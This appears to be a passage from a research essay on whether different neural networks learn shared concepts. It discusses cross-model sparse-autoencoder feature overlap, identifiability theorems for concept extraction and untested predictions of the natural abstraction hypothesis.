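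Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, translated four models' activity into a common space and trained a single autoencoder with 32,768 features on the result. For pairs of models, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either and got 0.59 to 0.61. If two models have equally many active features, each shares about three quarters of them with the other. A fifth model, not used to train the autoencoder, overlapped with the others about as much.

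Kim and colleagues had already tested these models for compatibility. They tried to translate each candidate's activity into a reference model's activity, and measured how often the result identified the right text out of 4,096. The models they kept scored at least 90%, and those they rejected scored 5% or less. The study therefore shows that compatible models can share features, but also that some models are almost entirely incompatible by this simple test.

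*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained one dictionary for several vision models. It found that the features most often active in all the models at once were also the most likely to appear in each model's separately trained autoencoder, even though those autoencoders were not trained to agree. Joint training favours widely shared concepts because they reduce the total error most, so a joint dictionary probably overstates how much models agree, while separate dictionaries understate it.

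Some agreement between networks doesn't require learning. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared single dimensions across 162 trained models and used untrained networks as a control. The untrained networks scored 0.22 for dimensions shared with each other, while random noise scored 0.03 against the trained models. Passing the same pictures through untrained networks is apparently enough to create some common structure. But that structure was very different from what trained networks learn, so it can't explain most of the agreement between trained networks.

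A shared feature can also play different roles in different models. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each feature reflected a model's input and how strongly it affected the output. These scores had average correlations of only 0.52 and 0.48 between pairs of models. So models can hold the same information but use it differently, which the translation theorem also allows.

### When data determine the concepts

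Autoencoders can learn different dictionaries from the same network because several dictionaries describe its activity equally well. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which this cannot happen, because the data determine a model's latent variables up to simple changes such as reordering or rescaling.

In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) treat a model as having two components: how often each concept occurs, and how concepts produce the network's activity. They give an example of two models that both predict the same activity, which takes two values, here called "on" and "off", equally often. In the first model, concept c always produces "on", concept d always produces "off", and each occurs half the time. In the second, concept a occurs three quarters of the time and produces "on" in two cases out of three, while concept b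 occurs the rest of the time and always produces "off". When the activity is "off", someone using the first model would be certain that d occurred, but someone using the second would consider a and b equally likely.

Ruling out such cases requires restrictions on the models. Squires and Ravikumar assume, roughly, that all the candidate models have the same source of noise and differ only in a reversible step before it. If two of them fit the data equally well, one model's concepts can be translated into the other's. The data leave open only translations that are compatible with the observer's assumptions about both the concepts and how they produce activity.

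Suppose the two psychologists assume that the abilities are independent with equal spread, and that test scores are weighted sums of them. The assumption about scores allows any reversible linear translation. If abilities follow bell curves, the assumption about abilities allows any rotation, so (v, m), (g, t) and infinitely many other pairs remain possible.

Suppose instead that each of v and m is equally likely to fall anywhere in a fixed range. The pupils fill a square when plotted by v and m. Plotted by g and t, they fill a diamond, in which anyone with an extreme g must have a t near zero. So g and t are not independent, which leaves v and m as the only candidates, apart from changes to their order and signs. This is a case of independent component analysis, one of the methods whose guarantees Squires and Ravikumar derive from their framework.

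The theorem can single out verbal ability even when each part of the data measures both verbal and numerical ability, whereas the natural latent over such parts is just the pair of abilities, in any form. But the theorem assumes that the two abilities are independent. A psychologist who thinks pupils good with words tend to be good with numbers would reject that assumption.

Peng and colleagues prove a different kind of uniqueness, based on sparsity. Suppose a network's activity is an exact combination of M atoms, with at most K active at a time, and that the atoms' directions are distinct enough to recover which ones are active. Suppose also that every combination of K atoms occurs, with enough variety in their strengths. Then no other dictionary can describe all the activity exactly while always using fewer than K active features. A dictionary with fewer than M features in total must sometimes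 use at least 2K at once.

This gives compression a result similar to the translation theorem. Under these assumptions, two equally efficient dictionaries must have the same features, whereas two programs for the coin flips could have equal lengths and different parts. The requirement that every combination occurs is strong, since in real text a feature for John Coltrane will rarely be active without one for jazz. Peng and colleagues note that the directions are no longer strictly unique for hierarchies like this, though the alternatives they consider agree on when each feature is active.

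Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, use several datasets to recover concepts. For example, one dataset might contain pictures of all kinds of objects, another pictures selected for dark red objects, and a third pictures selected for small ones. With enough variety in the selections, n + 2 datasets are enough to recover n concepts, even if the pictures depend on them non-linearly. The method recovers only concepts that affected the selection, so the results depend partly on which filters were chosen.

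The assumptions differ from those of Wentworth and Lorell in several ways:

| | Natural latent | Independent components | Sparse atoms | Filtered datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An observer can recover the concepts from | each part | the whole observation | the whole observation | the whole observation |
| Main further assumption | the parts are independent given the latent | the concepts are independent of one another | every combination of K atoms occurs | the filters are varied enough |
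| The observer supplies | a division into parts | a class of models | a limit on active features | the filters |
| Freedom that remains | any relabelling | order, sign and scale | order | order, scale and a constant shift |

The redundancy condition is therefore much stricter than what identifiability theorems usually require. Mediation also concerns independence between parts of the observation rather than between concepts. However, the translation theorem lets Bob use any latent that mediates, whereas an identifiability theorem applies only if both observers use the same class of models. Identifiability theorems don't require choosing how to divide the observation into parts, but they do require assumptions about how the world produces data.

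They also assume perfect knowledge of the data's probabilities, so they don't address all the disagreement between autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences they found to training, which can arrive at many different imperfect solutions. Two autoencoders could therefore disagree even if the data had a single best dictionary.

### The missing experiments

In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner complained that almost two years after Wentworth announced the project, nobody had run a major experiment on the natural abstraction hypothesis. This worried them because Wentworth considered the hypothesis mostly empirical. They also thought interpretability research was already making progress on it without the theory. Wentworth agreed that there had been few experiments, mentioned some simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits, and gave priority to finding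 the right definitions.

Both the mathematics and the evidence about shared features have advanced a great deal since then. But no one seems to have published a measurement of how well a feature from a large trained network meets the mediation and redundancy conditions. It also seems that no one has run an experiment like the one with invented towns, which would separate how widely a fact appears from how often it appears.

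The nearest evidence comes from studies of a single network. Lim and colleagues tried to predict which features would recur across seeds. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from frequency alone scored 0.61. Predictions from a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary scored 0.82, with features in crowded regions more likely to recur. They had expected the opposite, and suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that take up capacity in every run. Frequency evidently doesn't fully explain recurrence, but crowding doesn't measure how many separate places reveal a concept.

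Gerasimov and colleagues came closer to measuring that by recording the variety of words that activate each feature. Some stable features were active on concepts that people express in many different words, while the unstable ones included word fragments and punctuation. The natural latent test predicts roughly this pattern. But the stable features were also active more than twice as often on average, so compression predicts it too.

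Testing the redundancy condition directly looks feasible. Researchers could cut articles in half, take a feature such as "music", and measure how reliably each half alone reveals whether the article activates it. Mediation would be much harder to test, because two halves of an article share a language, a style and many topics, and no single feature could account for all of that. Researchers would have to test a large set of features together, or use a version of condensation in which each feature explains only part of the dependence.

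Researchers could estimate the mediation error by having a language model predict the second half of each article twice, once from the features alone and once from the features and the first half. The average number of bits saved by adding the first half estimates how much information the two halves share that the features don't capture. Researchers could then compare features that recur across seeds and models with equally common features that don't, to see whether the recurring ones are closer to natural latents.
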